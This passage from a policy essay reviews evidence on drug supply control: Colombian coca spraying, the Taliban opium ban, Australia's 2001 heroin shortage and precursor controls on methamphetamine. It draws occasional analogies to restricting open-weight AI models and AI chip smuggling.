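Here *s* is roughly the share of production costs that goes to land. Suppose, for illustration, that it is 0.2. Halving the land then multiplies output by 0.5^0.2, or about 0.87, so output falls by only 13 percent. It falls by less if producers respond by using more of the other inputs.

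Mejía and Restrepo fitted their model to data from before and after Plan Colombia began. They estimated that removing one more kilogram of cocaine from the US retail market cost the United States $940,000 through eradication and $175,000 through interdiction, which they define as attacks on trafficking rather than on crops. Seizures are cheaper because traffickers who lose a finished shipment lose everything they have spent on it so far. Even the lower figure is more than the $122,000 that Caulkins and Reuter gave as the retail price of a pure kilogram. The exact sums depend on the model's assumptions about how easily producers can replace land. The finding that interdiction costs less than eradication is easier to believe, because it follows from how little land contributes to the cost of cocaine.

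Colombia put more effort into seizures and laboratory raids from about 2006. In *Scarcity without Leviathan* (2020), Juan Camilo Castillo, Mejía and Restrepo studied how this affected Mexico, the main route to the United States. Their premise is that a shortage can increase sellers' total revenue if buyers cut back only a little as the price rises. Traffickers have no courts to protect their share of that money, so they use violence to compete for it.

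The study compared violence in Mexico with the timing of large cocaine seizures in Colombia. Killings in Mexico rose when the seizures made cocaine scarcer, especially near the US border and where several cartels competed. This pattern supports the explanation, because cocaine is worth most near the border and rival cartels have the most reason to fight over it. Castillo and his colleagues estimated that scarcity accounted for 10 to 14 percent of the increase in Mexican violence between 2006 and 2009, so most of the increase had other causes. Still, seizures that Colombia could count as a success contributed to killings in Mexico.

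Colombia stopped aerial spraying in 2015 because of its risks to health and the environment. The country's coca area reached 253,000 hectares in 2023, and the UN's *World Drug Report 2025* put global cocaine production that year at a record 3,708 tonnes, about a third more than in 2022. The end of spraying may have contributed to the increase, but fifteen years of spraying had not removed farmers' ability or desire to grow coca.

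### Displacement between neighbours and between countries

If spraying simply pushes coca elsewhere, the obvious place to look for it is the next municipality. Davalos and Morales (2019), in *Is there a balloon effect?*, did this with annual data on 1,116 Colombian municipalities from 2001 to 2010. They measured how much each municipality's coca area changed from one year to the next and related the change to the previous year's eradication there and in adjoining municipalities. In simplified form, their equation reads:

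change in coca area = a × spraying here + b × spraying next door + change in coca next door + other features + municipality effect + year effect

The equation includes the change in coca in neighbouring municipalities because coca growing in adjacent areas tends to rise and fall together. The calculation also includes effects that spread to a neighbouring municipality and back. If growers moved across municipal boundaries, spraying in one municipality should have increased coca in its neighbours.

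They found instead that each additional hectare sprayed reduced new coca by 0.08 hectares in the same municipality and by 0.03 hectares in neighbouring ones. When Dávalos and Morales extended the data to 2015, the reductions were 0.09 and 0.07 hectares. One possible explanation is that growers who see spray planes nearby expect to be sprayed next and plant less.

There were exceptions. In the earlier study, coca increased after the government allowed spraying in natural parks, and most of the increase was in neighbouring municipalities. In the later study, the same happened after the government allowed spraying in indigenous reserves. Ordinary spraying also had only small effects. Even counting the benefit to neighbours, the later estimates imply that the police had to spray about six hectares to prevent one hectare of new coca.

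The results are also less certain than they look because the police choose where to spray. They spray where coca is abundant, and coca in those places may rise or fall the next year for unrelated reasons. An earlier study by Rincón-Ruiz and Kallis found more coca next to sprayed municipalities. Davalos and Morales object that its method could only show that spraying and nearby coca occurred together, but their more elaborate equation does not fully solve the problem either.

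Even if coca did not move between neighbours, it could still move between countries. A farmer next door to a sprayed field sees the planes and faces much the same risk. A farmer 500 kilometres away faces little extra risk but still benefits if buyers offer more for coca. When coca left Peru in the 1990s, few Peruvian farmers had to move, because Colombian traffickers found other farmers to supply them.

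The equation would miss displacement of this kind. It estimates effects in adjoining municipalities, and its year effect removes any change that affects all of Colombia equally. If spraying raised the price of coca and growers across the country planted more in response, the year effect would absorb the extra planting. Coca planted in Peru or Bolivia would not be in the data.

Maps from the two studies are at least consistent with long-distance movement. In 2001 coca was concentrated in the Amazon region, and by 2010 it was also concentrated on the Pacific coast and in the north. Dávalos and Morales also cite two studies showing that Colombian coca increased when coca in Peru and Bolivia declined, although neither took account of how eradication in one place affects another.

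### The Taliban ban

Before 2022, Afghanistan produced about 80 percent of the world's illegal opium, the raw material of heroin. The Taliban, who had seized power in August 2021, outlawed poppy growing and all narcotics in April 2022. They began enforcing the ban with the crop harvested in 2023, so the 2022 harvest went ahead. Global Issues' *Afghanistan* (2022) reported that the area under poppy had grown by 32 percent, to the third-largest since monitoring began.

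The UN Office on Drugs and Crime (UNODC) monitors the crop with satellite images and field visits. The figures below for 2022 to 2025 come mainly from UNODC's *Afghanistan Opium Survey 2025* (2025). Those for 2026 come from two summaries of the next survey, Bjelica's *Afghan Opium Poppy Cultivation on the Rise* (2026) and Afghan Paper's *تولید تریاک در افغانستان پنج برابر بیشتر شده است* (2026).

| Year | Area (hectares) | Opium (tonnes) | Farmers' income from opium (million dollars) |
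|---|---|---|---|
| 2022 | 232,000 | 6,200 | 1,360 |
| 2023 | 10,800 | 333 | 113 |
| 2024 | 12,800 | 433 | 260 |
| 2025 | 10,200 | 296 | 134 |
| 2026 | over 43,000 | just under 1,500 | about 525 |

Poppy cultivation in Helmand, the southern province that had grown more than half of Afghanistan's crop, fell from 122,045 hectares in 2022 to 142 in 2023, a far steeper drop than any recorded in Colombia.

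Opium had long sold for less than $100 a kilogram in Afghanistan, but it averaged $780 in 2024 and $570 in 2025. The price of heroin there rose from about $2,200 a kilogram before the ban to more than $6,000 in early 2024. In most European countries with data, the purity-adjusted price of heroin had roughly doubled by 2024.

This increase bears on the dispute over how source prices affect street prices. Caulkins and Reuter noted that earlier jumps in Afghan opium prices had little visible effect on heroin prices in London. The increase of about $4,000 a kilogram after the ban is $4 a gram, far less than a pure gram of heroin already cost in Europe. If dealers had passed on the extra cost dollar for dollar, the European price could not have doubled. Either they raised prices by a similar percentage at each stage, or heroin had become scarce enough for buyers to bid the price up. Scarcity is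 plausible because the harvest had fallen far more than in earlier bad years.

### Stockpiles

European heroin prices did not rise sharply until 2024, although production had collapsed the year before. Dry opium keeps well, and traders held large stocks after years of large harvests. KabulNow (2026) reports a UNODC estimate that Afghan stocks could last until the end of 2026 if people use as much as they did before the ban. The harvests of 2023, 2024 and 2025 totalled 1,062 tonnes, about a sixth of the 2022 harvest, so traders must have met much of the demand from stocks.

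A ban can raise the price of opium even when stockpiles remain, because their owners know that opium will be hard to replace and can hold out for more. The Afghan ban therefore enriched anyone with opium in storage and ruined farmers who had none. The stockpiles also made the ban's effects hard to judge, because heroin remained available for years after most Afghan fields had switched to other crops.

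Prices fell in 2025 even though that year's harvest was the smallest of the three. UNODC says the market may have calmed after the initial shock, traders may have sold their stocks faster, or other countries may have started producing more.

By inference, existing AI models would be an even greater obstacle to a ban on new open-weight releases than opium stockpiles are to a ban on growing poppies. Opium stockpiles run out as people consume them, but running a model does not use up its weights, so people could keep using every model released before the ban. The ban could affect only how far the best open-weight model fell behind newer closed ones.

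### Growers elsewhere

Farmers outside Afghanistan have replaced only a small part of the lost crop. World Border Congress' *Myanmar's opium cultivation reaches ten-year peak* reports that Myanmar's poppy area grew by 17 percent in 2025, from 45,200 to 53,100 hectares. Myanmar was the largest known source of illegal opium that year. But the extra 7,900 hectares equal less than 4 percent of the roughly 222,000 that Afghanistan had lost, and years of civil conflict in Myanmar would probably have encouraged poppy growing even without the fall in Afghan production.

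There are also signs that poppy growing moved to countries closer to Afghanistan. Two nearby countries destroyed 13,200 hectares of poppy in 2023, up from 5,868 the year before, according to UNODC. Growers there may have planted more, or the authorities may have searched more thoroughly. Bjelica gives more direct evidence from interviews with two Afghans who had gone to the borderlands of Pakistan and Iran to grow poppy.

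Some of the displacement took place within Afghanistan. Badakhshan, a mountainous province in the northeast, had 4,305 hectares of poppy in 2022 and 7,408 in 2024, when the old growing areas in the south had almost none.

Users and traffickers may also have turned to other drugs. Around Afghanistan, authorities seized methamphetamine more often after the ban than before it, and its price fell, so the ban on all narcotics does not seem to have made that drug scarce. Amu TV reports a UN warning that traffickers and heroin users may increasingly switch to synthetic opioids, which are more dangerous. If that happens on a large scale, the ban could cause more deaths in the countries where Afghan heroin used to be sold.

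### The return of poppy in 2026

Afghan farmers planted more than four times as much poppy in 2026 as in 2025, and better rain helped output rise fivefold. About three-quarters of the area was in the northeast. According to ABC News' *UN reports a sharp rise in Afghanistan poppy cultivation* (2026), farmers hid small plots in cereal fields or behind compound walls. Afghan Paper reports that farmers in Helmand hid more than 90 percent of the poppy fields there.

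Taliban spokesman Qani rejected the survey, according to Pajhwok Afghan News' *UNODC reports rise in opium poppy cultivation, production in Afghanistan* (2026). Global Issues' *Afghanistan opium production jumps fivefold as farmers find ways round Taliban ban* (2026) reports that the authorities say they destroyed 22,000 hectares of poppy in 2026. UNODC thinks it is too early to call the increase a lasting resurgence. Even after the increase, the whole country grew less than half as much poppy as Helmand alone had in 2022.

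Farmers have a strong motive to break the ban. In 2025 a hectare of poppy earned about $17,000 in Helmand, compared with roughly $800 for wheat and $1,600 for cotton. Farmers told Bjelica about debts, water shortages and poor returns from legal crops. The ban also strengthened the motive to grow poppy, because it made opium scarce and so multiplied what a farmer could earn from a hidden plot. To keep production low, the Taliban must keep frightening or paying farmers for as long as the price stays high.

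### Why the Afghan ban cut production

The Taliban had just won a war and controlled the land, and no rival army protected poppy growers in Helmand. The Colombian state sprayed from the air largely because it could not safely send people in on the ground, and guerrillas often shot at the planes. Peru's experience also supports the explanation that control of the land matters, because large-scale coca eradication there began only after the government had broken the Shining Path guerrillas, who had protected growers.

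Because the Taliban controlled the land, they could also threaten farmers as well as destroy their crops. Most Afghan farmers planted no poppy after the ban. In Colombia, spraying killed about 90% of the coca bushes it hit, but growers could replant and had little else to fear. Dávalos and Morales report that the Colombian authorities prosecuted only 162 people for offences related to coca growing in 2009, when nearly 57,000 families grew it.

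In Badakhshan, where Taliban control was weaker, farmers burned tractors and put up roadblocks to stop eradication in 2025, and the authorities temporarily suspended it. UNODC cites reports that around a dozen civilians died in the clashes. Badakhshan had almost ten times as much poppy as Helmand that year, although the same government enforced the same ban in both provinces. A government that answers to voters might be unable or unwilling to enforce a ban that led to such violence.

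Supply also depends on whether growers elsewhere can replace a lost crop, and a country's share of world production is not enough to predict that. Peru grew more than half of the world's coca in 1995, but Colombia replaced it within a few years because the traffickers, their laboratories and their money were already there, along with land the state did not control. No country had a comparable advantage when Afghanistan stopped producing. The comparison is slightly unfair, though, because Colombia needed about five years to make up for Peru's losses and the Afghan ban has had only four harvests. Poppy growers in Myanmar, Pakistan and Iran may yet close more of the gap.

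No published work applies these conditions to AI, but they suggest where a ban on open-weight releases could succeed. A government could enforce a ban on companies in its own territory more easily than the Taliban could on farmers, because large developers are few and easy to find. But an American ban would not bind foreign developers, including Chinese ones, so whether it made capable open-weight models scarce would depend on how far behind those developers were. If they were only months behind, they would already have the buyers, equipment and skills, as Colombia did in 1995.

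## The Australian heroin shortage of 2001

At the beginning of 2001, heroin became scarce across Australia within a few weeks. Nearly all of it came from Myanmar, where farmers were growing about as much opium as the year before, so the interruption probably happened between the poppy fields and buyers in Australia. The shortage was large and lasted for years, and it is unusually well documented because Australia had begun to survey drug users regularly in the 1990s.

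The shortage followed a boom in the 1990s. Heroin had become cheaper and purer, and by 1999 opioid overdoses killed as many people in Sydney and Melbourne as traffic accidents did, according to Moore and Schnepel (2021), in *Opioid Use, Health and Crime*.

### Price and purity

Caulkins and Reuter report that the price of a pure gram of heroin tripled from $750 in 2000 to $2,250 in 2001, then fell to $1,500 in 2002 and 2003. The figures, apparently in Australian dollars, come from *Heroin Markets in Australia* (Moore, Caulkins and colleagues, 2005), which used police seizure records and surveys of drug users in the state of Victoria. The largest American price jump on Caulkins and Reuter's list is 59 percent, for methamphetamine in 1995.

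Users paid only about 50 percent more for an ordinary, diluted gram in 2001 than in 2000, according to *Illicit drugs in Australia* (Moore, Caulkins and Dietze, 2005). Since the price of a pure gram tripled, purity must have fallen by about half.

*The causes, course and consequences of the heroin shortage in Australia* (Degenhardt, Day and Hall, 2004) reports that the typical purity of heroin seized by the New South Wales police fell from 65 percent in early 2000 to 28 percent in mid-2001. However, purity had already dropped to 38 percent by the second quarter of 2000, months before anyone noticed a shortage. Supply may have started to tighten earlier than users realised, or the police samples may be erratic.

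The shortage was worst from January to April 2001. In February, 41 people who injected drugs in Kings Cross, an inner district of Sydney, said that finding heroin took them 90 minutes, up from 10 before Christmas. A survey in the middle of the year found a much smaller increase, from 11 minutes to 15. Degenhardt, Day and Hall report that most regular users in that year's national survey still called heroin easy to get, but Moore and Schnepel cite the same survey as showing that 88 percent found it difficult.

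By 2006 regular users could obtain heroin again, but it was still weaker and more expensive than in the 1990s, according to Gilmour, Degenhardt and colleagues (2006), in *Using intervention time series analyses to assess the effects of imperfectly identifiable natural events*.

### The fall in overdoses

Opioid overdose deaths among people aged 15 to 54 in Australia fell 65 percent, from 1,116 in 1999 to 386 in 2001, according to national death statistics. *The "lessons" of the Australian "heroin shortage"* (Degenhardt, Day and colleagues, 2006) reports that the number stayed at about that level for the next three years. Hospital, ambulance and coroners' records in New South Wales also showed fewer overdoses. Caulkins and Reuter put the fall at up to 80 percent within three months.

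Moore, Caulkins and colleagues compared monthly ambulance calls for heroin overdoses in Victoria with the price of a pure gram. Their model has an elasticity of -1.12:

overdoses = constant × price^(−1.12)

If the price triples, the formula predicts 3^(−1.12), or about 0.29, times as many overdoses, a fall of 71 percent. At double the original price, as in 2002, the predicted fall is 54 percent. The formula describes how price and overdoses moved together and does not prove that price alone caused the change.

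Moore and Schnepel have better evidence of cause because they followed individuals. They identified 6,886 people in New South Wales whom the police had charged with using or possessing opioids before the shortage, and tracked their deaths and criminal charges until 2008. For comparison they used 25,814 people charged over other illegal drugs. In essence, they calculated:

effect = change among opioid users − change among users of other drugs

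Anything that affected both groups equally, such as a general change in policing, cancels out in this calculation. Opioid-related deaths fell by 36 to 56 percent relative to the comparison group, and deaths from other causes did not detectably rise. Over eight years, the shortage saved the lives of about one in 48 of the opioid users.

Moore and Schnepel report an elasticity of only about -0.1, compared with -1.12 from Victoria, but much of the gap comes from how their figure is calculated. It is roughly the percentage fall in deaths divided by the percentage rise in price, which they put at 400 percent. Even if deaths had fallen to zero, the result would have been only -0.25, so their low figure does not mean that heroin users ignored the price.

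### Three seizures from one smuggling organisation

In January 2000, authorities seized 126 kilograms of heroin at Bangkok airport. It belonged to a multinational organisation that supplied Australia and Canada, and nobody claims that the loss affected the market in either country. On 2 September, Canadian authorities seized about 100 kilograms from the same organisation in Vancouver. Researchers compared Vancouver's heroin market in the 30 days before and after this second seizure and found no change.

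The Vancouver seizure mattered because the investigation led police to a front company in Fiji called Prime Success Enterprises. In October the authorities dismantled the company and seized another 357 kilograms. The Australian Federal Police said the operation had exposed a sophisticated way of hiding heroin in legitimate cargo and had removed some very important facilitators. These were middlemen who connected the people financing shipments in Southeast Asia with distributors in Australia. The shortage began two or three months later.

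Heroin was cheap enough in Asia for smugglers to absorb the loss of a shipment. Degenhardt, Day and Hall report that a 700-gram block cost about A$20,000 in Hong Kong and A$100,000 in New South Wales. At those prices, 100 kilograms cost about A$2.9 million in Hong Kong and was worth about A$14.3 million in New South Wales. Before other expenses, the profit from one successful delivery would pay to replace four lost ones.

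A smuggling organisation takes longer to replace than a shipment of heroin. It needs people who trust each other, a reliable hiding method and a business whose cargo looks ordinary. Degenhardt, Reuter and colleagues (2005), in *Evaluating explanations of the Australian 'heroin shortage'*, note that anyone who takes over from an experienced smuggler faces higher costs, because smugglers learn by doing. If an organisation delivers 100 kilograms a month, seizing one shipment removes at most 100 kilograms from the market, while dismantling the organisation removes 1,200 kilograms in the first year unless others make up the difference.

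In a market with many smugglers, others usually replace those who stop. But Australia had only six major heroin suppliers in the late 1990s, according to police sources whom Degenhardt, Reuter and colleagues interviewed. The three smaller ones reportedly stopped after the authorities seized about a tonne of heroin in 1998 and 1999. After seizures of similar size over the following year, the three largest cut their shipments to Australia but kept supplying other countries. If this account is right, enforcement worked partly by deterring suppliers that the police never shut down.

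The heroin case suggests that breaking up a group that smuggles AI chips should also do more than seizing one of its shipments, provided that few other groups can take its place. The same tactic would achieve much less against published weights, because their users do not need further deliveries.

### The dispute over the cause

The case for enforcement also includes evidence beyond the Fiji operation. The Australian Federal Police's funding and its presence in Asia both roughly doubled between 1997 and 2000. Its heroin seizures rose from an average of 127 kilograms a year in the mid-1990s to 524 kilograms a year over the next three years. Meanwhile, the number of seizures nearly halved, which suggests that officers were finding much larger shipments.

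Degenhardt and her colleagues wrote in 2006 that seizures in 2000 equalled about 30 percent of annual consumption, compared with 10 percent in earlier studies that had found no effect on prices. But in 2005, a team with some of the same members had described a tonne of heroin as about a sixth of annual consumption, which implies a market nearly twice as large. The share police removed is therefore very uncertain.

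Others attributed the shortage to conditions in Asia. The Taliban had banned poppy growing in July 2000, but almost none of Australia's heroin came from Afghanistan, and the ban first affected the 2001 harvest, after the shortage had begun. Lower production in Myanmar was a more plausible cause, because drought and eradication had reduced the country's opium output between 1996 and 1999. But Hong Kong and Vancouver also got heroin from Southeast Asia and had no similar shortage.

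The comparison with Canada is less clear, because heroin overdoses also fell in British Columbia in 2001, as Wood and colleagues pointed out in 2006. Caulkins and Reuter replied that British Columbia's decline looked quite different from Australia's, which was abrupt. Degenhardt and her colleagues also mention shortages in other countries at least a year after Australia's. Asian supply may therefore have been weakening, which would have made seized heroin harder to replace, but that does not explain why Australia ran short first and so suddenly.

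Asian heroin output did not collapse, although a popular theory among users and police held that producers had switched to methamphetamine. Degenhardt and colleagues found that many producers had started making methamphetamine as well. But processing the opium harvest occupied a heroin laboratory for only about a month, so producers could make both drugs.

Traffickers might still have switched from heroin to methamphetamine. In September 2000, Australian police intercepted one container of heroin and another of methamphetamine that the same facilitators had arranged for different financiers. A switch by these facilitators could explain why the shortage affected only Australia. But it would have reduced the heroin supply only if they lacked the capacity to ship both drugs, and nobody found evidence of such a limit.

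Some people suspected that traffickers had created the shortage to raise the price. That would have required rival criminals to give up sales together and trust each other not to cheat. Others thought that traffickers had redirected heroin to China's growing market, but this doesn't explain why they would abandon Australia, where a block sold for five times its price in Hong Kong, unless the risk there had risen.

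Paul Dietze and John Fitzgerald questioned the word "shortage," arguing in 2002 that the late 1990s had been a glut and that supply might merely have returned to normal. Degenhardt and her colleagues responded by analyzing 17 indicators from New South Wales with a statistical method that reduces many data series to a few underlying patterns. The strongest pattern, a contrast between the months before and after January 2001, accounted for 47 percent of the variation, while a pattern matching the glut accounted for 8 percent.

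This supports their view that the change in 2001 was real and abrupt. They also concluded that the glut and the shortage were independent events because the two patterns were uncorrelated, but the method always produces uncorrelated patterns, so the lack of correlation is not evidence of independence. Their own explanation links the two events, because it says that a few large organisations created the glut and that supply fell when those organisations withdrew.

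Degenhardt, Reuter and colleagues concluded that several causes combined to produce the shortage: heroin had become so cheap in Australia that profits were thin, better enforcement made large shipments riskier, and lost heroin was harder to replace. Caulkins and Reuter call interdiction the most plausible explanation, but note that Alex Wodak and others disagree. The timing and the absence of a similar shortage elsewhere support the interdiction explanation. But almost all the evidence about the traffickers' decisions comes from police forces, which had an interest in taking credit, and much of it is from classified documents that other researchers cannot check. Enforcement probably contributed, but nobody can say whether it would have been enough to cause the shortage by itself.

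### What users did next

Many users turned to other drugs. In New South Wales they injected more cocaine, and in Victoria they injected more methamphetamine, benzodiazepines (a class of sedatives) and prescription opioids. Among the people Moore and Schnepel followed, cocaine possession charges rose by about 120 percent in the first year and then returned to their earlier level.

Researchers disagree about whether the shortage caused a lasting switch to amphetamines. Caulkins and Reuter cite a study by Longo and colleagues that raised this concern and one by Snowball and colleagues that disputed it. Methamphetamine use was already growing before 2001, so a later increase in the whole population is weak evidence of a switch. Moore and Schnepel therefore provide a more useful test, because they compared heroin users with other drug users. They found that methamphetamine charges rose by 37 percent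 in the first year and stayed higher throughout the eight years. This is the best evidence that some users switched permanently, but the increase was only about four charges a year per 1,000 opioid users.

Violence was a more serious harm at first. Charges for violent offences rose by 41 percent in the first year. Murder charges against people in the opioid group rose from one in the year before the shortage to 23 in 2001, about a fifth of all murders in New South Wales that year. Burglary, robbery and car theft also increased. Most of these increases had faded by the third year, although assaults and homicides remained somewhat higher. Moore and Schnepel estimate that the costs of crime roughly equalled the value of the lives saved in the first year, but that the benefits far exceeded the costs over eight years.

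Fewer people probably began using heroin, though the evidence is indirect. Most people who ever try a drug first do so within a narrow age range, so a shortage lasting a few years could prevent some of them from starting. Degenhardt, Day and Hall report estimates that the number of regular users fell substantially in 2001, especially among the young. But researchers derived those estimates partly from overdoses and arrests, so the estimates could have fallen even if the same people were only using heroin less often. Some young people may also have started using stimulants instead.

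### Unusual conditions

Few other countries could expect the same result. A handful of organisations had brought in most of Australia's heroin by sea, in shipments large enough that losing one could expose a whole network. Australia is an island, so its borders are easier to watch than long land frontiers. Users also had no domestic source of heroin, though local manufacturers could supply them with methamphetamine.

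The Australian market was also small by world standards, so international suppliers could abandon it and keep most of their business. Treatment and clean needles were widely available, which probably limited the harm when users switched drugs. Caulkins and Reuter observe that a government can increase street arrests fairly predictably by hiring more police, but it cannot reliably produce a shortage, because most past shortages depended partly on luck.

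The shortage also made the operation harder to repeat in Australia, because couriers, mail packages and small groups replaced many of the large cargo shipments. These methods are less efficient, which may help explain why heroin stayed expensive, but they left the police with fewer large organisations to dismantle.

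## Controls on the chemicals used to make methamphetamine and fentanyl

Methamphetamine and fentanyl are synthetic drugs, made from chemicals rather than crops. Governments therefore have no crops to destroy, and a methamphetamine laboratory can fit in a motel bathroom. But producers need precursors, the chemicals that become part of the finished drug. Illegal producers usually get these from the legal chemical industry, so governments can try to cut off the supply there.

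This approach is attractive because very few companies make some of the chemicals. For years American producers made methamphetamine from ephedrine or pseudoephedrine, two closely related ingredients of cold medicines. Making either one takes a complex, large-scale industrial process (Dobkin, Nicosia and Weinberg, 2013, *Are Supply-Side Drug Control Efforts Effective?*). Only nine factories in the world made them, according to Correctional News' *History Suggests Meth Epidemic is Controllable*, which summarises reporting by the Portland Oregonian. Nine factories are much easier to watch than thousands of coca farmers. Advanced chips, the comparable input for AI, also come from very few plants.

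Governments cannot simply ban these chemicals, because some are ingredients in cold medicine that millions of people take. Instead, they usually limit how much one customer can buy, require sellers to keep records, or close companies that supply illegal laboratories.

### The methamphetamine shortage of 1995

In mid-1995 the US government closed two large suppliers that were diverting precursors to methamphetamine producers. In *The War on Drugs*, Dobkin and Nicosia (2009) studied the effects in California by comparing prices, purity, admissions and arrests before and after the closures. They also checked whether the figures for other drugs changed at the same time.

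| Measure | Change after the closures | Recovery |
|---|---|---|
| Price of methamphetamine | tripled | complete within 4 months |
| Purity | fell from 90 to 20 percent | nearly complete within 18 months |
| Amphetamine-related hospital admissions | fell 50 percent | nearly complete within 18 months |
| Amphetamine-related treatment admissions | fell 35 percent | nearly complete within 18 months |
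| Felony methamphetamine arrests | fell 50 percent | nearly complete within 18 months |

Methamphetamine use among people under arrest also fell by 55 percent. Giommoni, Stuart Jepsen and Murray (2025) report in their review of 26 studies, *Does Regulating Drug Precursors Affect Illicit Drug Markets?*, that hospital admissions for marijuana, heroin and cocaine did not change, so a general change in hospitals or in drug use cannot explain the fall. Property and violent crime did not fall substantially, although many police agencies blamed methamphetamine for both.

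Prices had recovered by the end of 1995, more than a year before purity and hospital admissions did. A gram at 20 percent purity contains less than a quarter as much of the drug as a gram at 90 percent, so users were still getting a much weaker product after the price had returned to normal. Judging by price alone would therefore have made the shortage seem shorter than it was.

The size of the first drop can also mislead. Reuter and Caulkins (2003), in *Does precursor regulation make a difference?*, argued that researchers should add up the effect over its whole life, because drug markets adapt. Dobkin and Nicosia's figures allow a rough version of that sum. If hospital admissions fell by half and then recovered steadily over 18 months, the total saving was:

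½ × 0.5 × 18 months = 4.5 months of normal admissions

That is a good return on closing two companies, but "halved" makes it sound larger.

Cunningham and Liu found that federal precursor rules cut methamphetamine-related hospital admissions in western states in 1989, 1995 and 1997. In a response to the study, Reuter and Caulkins doubted part of this finding. Emergency visits for cocaine, heroin and marijuana also fell after the 1989 rule, while the Colombian and US governments were attacking the cocaine trade because traffickers had murdered a Colombian presidential candidate. Part of the fall in methamphetamine cases may have had the same unknown cause.

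The evidence for 1995 is better. Nationwide, emergency visits involving methamphetamine fell 31 percent while visits involving other drugs rose 6 percent. In San Diego, the share of male arrestees who tested positive for methamphetamine fell from 41 percent in 1994 to 29 percent in 1996. The national price series that Reuter and Caulkins used shows no increase in 1995, but it could easily have missed a four-month spike in California.

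### How producers replaced the chemicals

American lawmakers extended their controls as methamphetamine producers switched from one source of precursors to another. Dobkin and colleagues recount that a 1988 law regulated ephedrine and pseudoephedrine as bulk powder but not as finished medicines. Congress then restricted ephedrine tablets, and producers switched to pseudoephedrine. Between August 1994 and June 1995, one family with three shops in southern California sold about 82,000 pounds of it, according to the Los Angeles Times' *Illegal Drug Makers Buying Up Sinus Pills From Stores*. Later laws limited large sales of pseudoephedrine but exempted pills in blister packs, so producers could still use those.

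Between 2004 and 2006, 35 states restricted retail sales of these medicines. Shops had to keep them behind the counter or in a locked cabinet and limit how much each customer bought, and most states also required buyers to show identification. Police soon found far fewer laboratories. WAMC's *Mexican Ice Replaces Home-Cooked Meth in U.S* (2007) reported falls of 55 percent in Missouri and 88 percent in Nebraska.

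States passed their laws at different times, so Dobkin and colleagues could compare states that already had a law with states that did not. They estimated that the laws reduced the number of laboratories in a state by 36 percent and domestic production by about 25 percent. Production fell by less because most of the lost laboratories were small. The researchers found no increase in the quality-adjusted price, and no change in arrests or in positive drug tests among workers and hospital patients. Users had apparently switched to methamphetamine from elsewhere, mainly Mexico.

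Giommoni and colleagues describe a later study by Freylejer and Orr that measured this displacement. The restrictions raised the cost of making methamphetamine in the United States by 114 to 190 percent. Imports then grew from about 60 percent of the market to 75 to 85 percent near the Mexican border, and from 40 percent to 60 to 75 percent in the areas farthest from it. Prices rose by 30 to 35 percent near the border and by 40 to 55 percent far from it. The switch to Mexican supply prevented 62 to 83 percent of the price increase that would otherwise have occurred.

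The two studies differ on whether the price rose, but both find that imports made up for most of the lost supply. Freylejer and Orr's estimates also show that imports did not replace all of it, since users far from the border still paid about 50% more.

Mexico began limiting imports of the same chemicals in 2005 and announced a complete ban in 2007. That year the price of a pure gram of methamphetamine in the United States rose from $150 to $284, according to the U.S. Department of Justice's *Methamphetamine*, and the share of workers who tested positive for the drug fell by 39 percent. As methamphetamine imports from Mexico shrank, small American laboratories revived. Organisers sent people from shop to shop to buy the legal maximum in each, and one couple in Fresno paid homeless people about $30 apiece to do it.

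By late 2008 the Mexican producers had adapted too. They smuggled the banned chemicals by indirect routes, imported related ones that the law did not cover, and turned to production methods that needed neither ephedrine nor pseudoephedrine, according to the U.S. Department of Justice's *Drug Availability in the United States*. *The influence of transformations in supply on methamphetamine initiation* reports that by 2010 most methamphetamine in the United States was made without either chemical. The number of methamphetamine samples that authorities seized rose by 75 percent between 2014 and 2019. The nine factories had been a good target only while producers depended on them, and the controls gave producers a strong reason to stop depending on them.

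Methamphetamine production may be unusually hard to restrict. Giommoni and colleagues judged 14 of 37 precursor controls effective. Most of the ineffective controls covered chemicals that illegal producers did not use, affected only small laboratories, or left another source open. Successful controls on methamphetamine typically worked for four months to two years, whereas a 1989 control affected heroin for two to five years. Giommoni and colleagues suggest that heroin and cocaine producers have fewer alternative chemicals and cannot move as easily.

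The most surprising success in the review is a 2006 US rule on a chemical used to refine cocaine. Afterward, cocaine prices doubled, the number of people who had used the drug in the past year fell by 32 percent, and neither recovered much for at least five years. However, Colombia stepped up seizures and laboratory raids at about the same time, which could explain some or all of these changes. Giommoni and colleagues want researchers to check whether other countries that import South American cocaine had a similar shortage. Cunningham co-wrote nearly half of the studies in the review, so its findings are less independent than one might assume from their number.

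### From OxyContin to heroin and fentanyl

Giommoni and colleagues found no evidence that users switched to other drugs after precursor controls. Users did switch when American authorities and companies restricted prescription opioids, which belong to the same family of painkillers as heroin and fentanyl.

From the 1990s, drug companies sold opioids such as OxyContin so widely that millions of Americans became addicted. The authorities later made the pills harder to get. In 2010 OxyContin's manufacturer also replaced the original pill with one that was hard to crush, because people often crushed the drug to snort or inject it. Misuse of OxyContin fell, but many users switched to heroin, which was cheaper. Economists who compared states found that heroin deaths rose most where OxyContin misuse had been most common. The new pill did not reduce opioid overdose deaths overall.

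Heroin was a much closer substitute for OxyContin than any other drug was for methamphetamine, since it produces similar effects and relieves the same withdrawal symptoms. Dealers were already selling it. People who switched also faced a greater risk, because they went from pills of known strength to powder of unknown strength.

The restrictions also had a slower benefit. Fewer people started on prescription opioids, so fewer went on to heroin or fentanyl. Inter-American Dialogue's *The Surprising Factors Behind the Decline in the Fentanyl Epidemic* mentions this as one possible reason why deaths eventually fell. The restrictions may have harmed people who were already addicted while protecting younger people from becoming addicted. A study that covered only the first five years would have found mostly the harm.

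Fentanyl entered North American drug markets in large quantities around 2014. It is many times stronger than heroin, and dealers sold it as heroin, mixed with heroin or pressed into counterfeit pills, so many people took it without choosing to. Deaths from synthetic opioids rose more than 25-fold in 15 years.

The new OxyContin pill helped enlarge the group of people who bought opioids from street dealers, though it did not create the fentanyl trade. *Potency-Enhancing Synthetics in the Drug Overdose Epidemic* (Montero, Bourgois and Friedman, 2022) draws on years of fieldwork among drug users in Philadelphia and Tijuana. It links the spread of fentanyl partly to the drug supply networks that already existed on each coast.

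### Does prohibition make drugs more potent?

Fentanyl is the standard example for people who argue that prohibition favours stronger drugs. The argument rests on the cost of smuggling, which depends more on the size of a package than on the number of doses in it:

smuggling cost per dose = smuggling cost per kilogram ÷ doses per kilogram

Suppose smuggling a kilogram of any drug across a border costs $20,000. If a kilogram of heroin contains 20,000 doses, smuggling adds $1 to the cost of each dose. A kilogram of a drug fifty times as strong contains a million doses, so smuggling adds two cents to each. Stricter enforcement raises the cost per kilogram and so increases the stronger drug's cost advantage.

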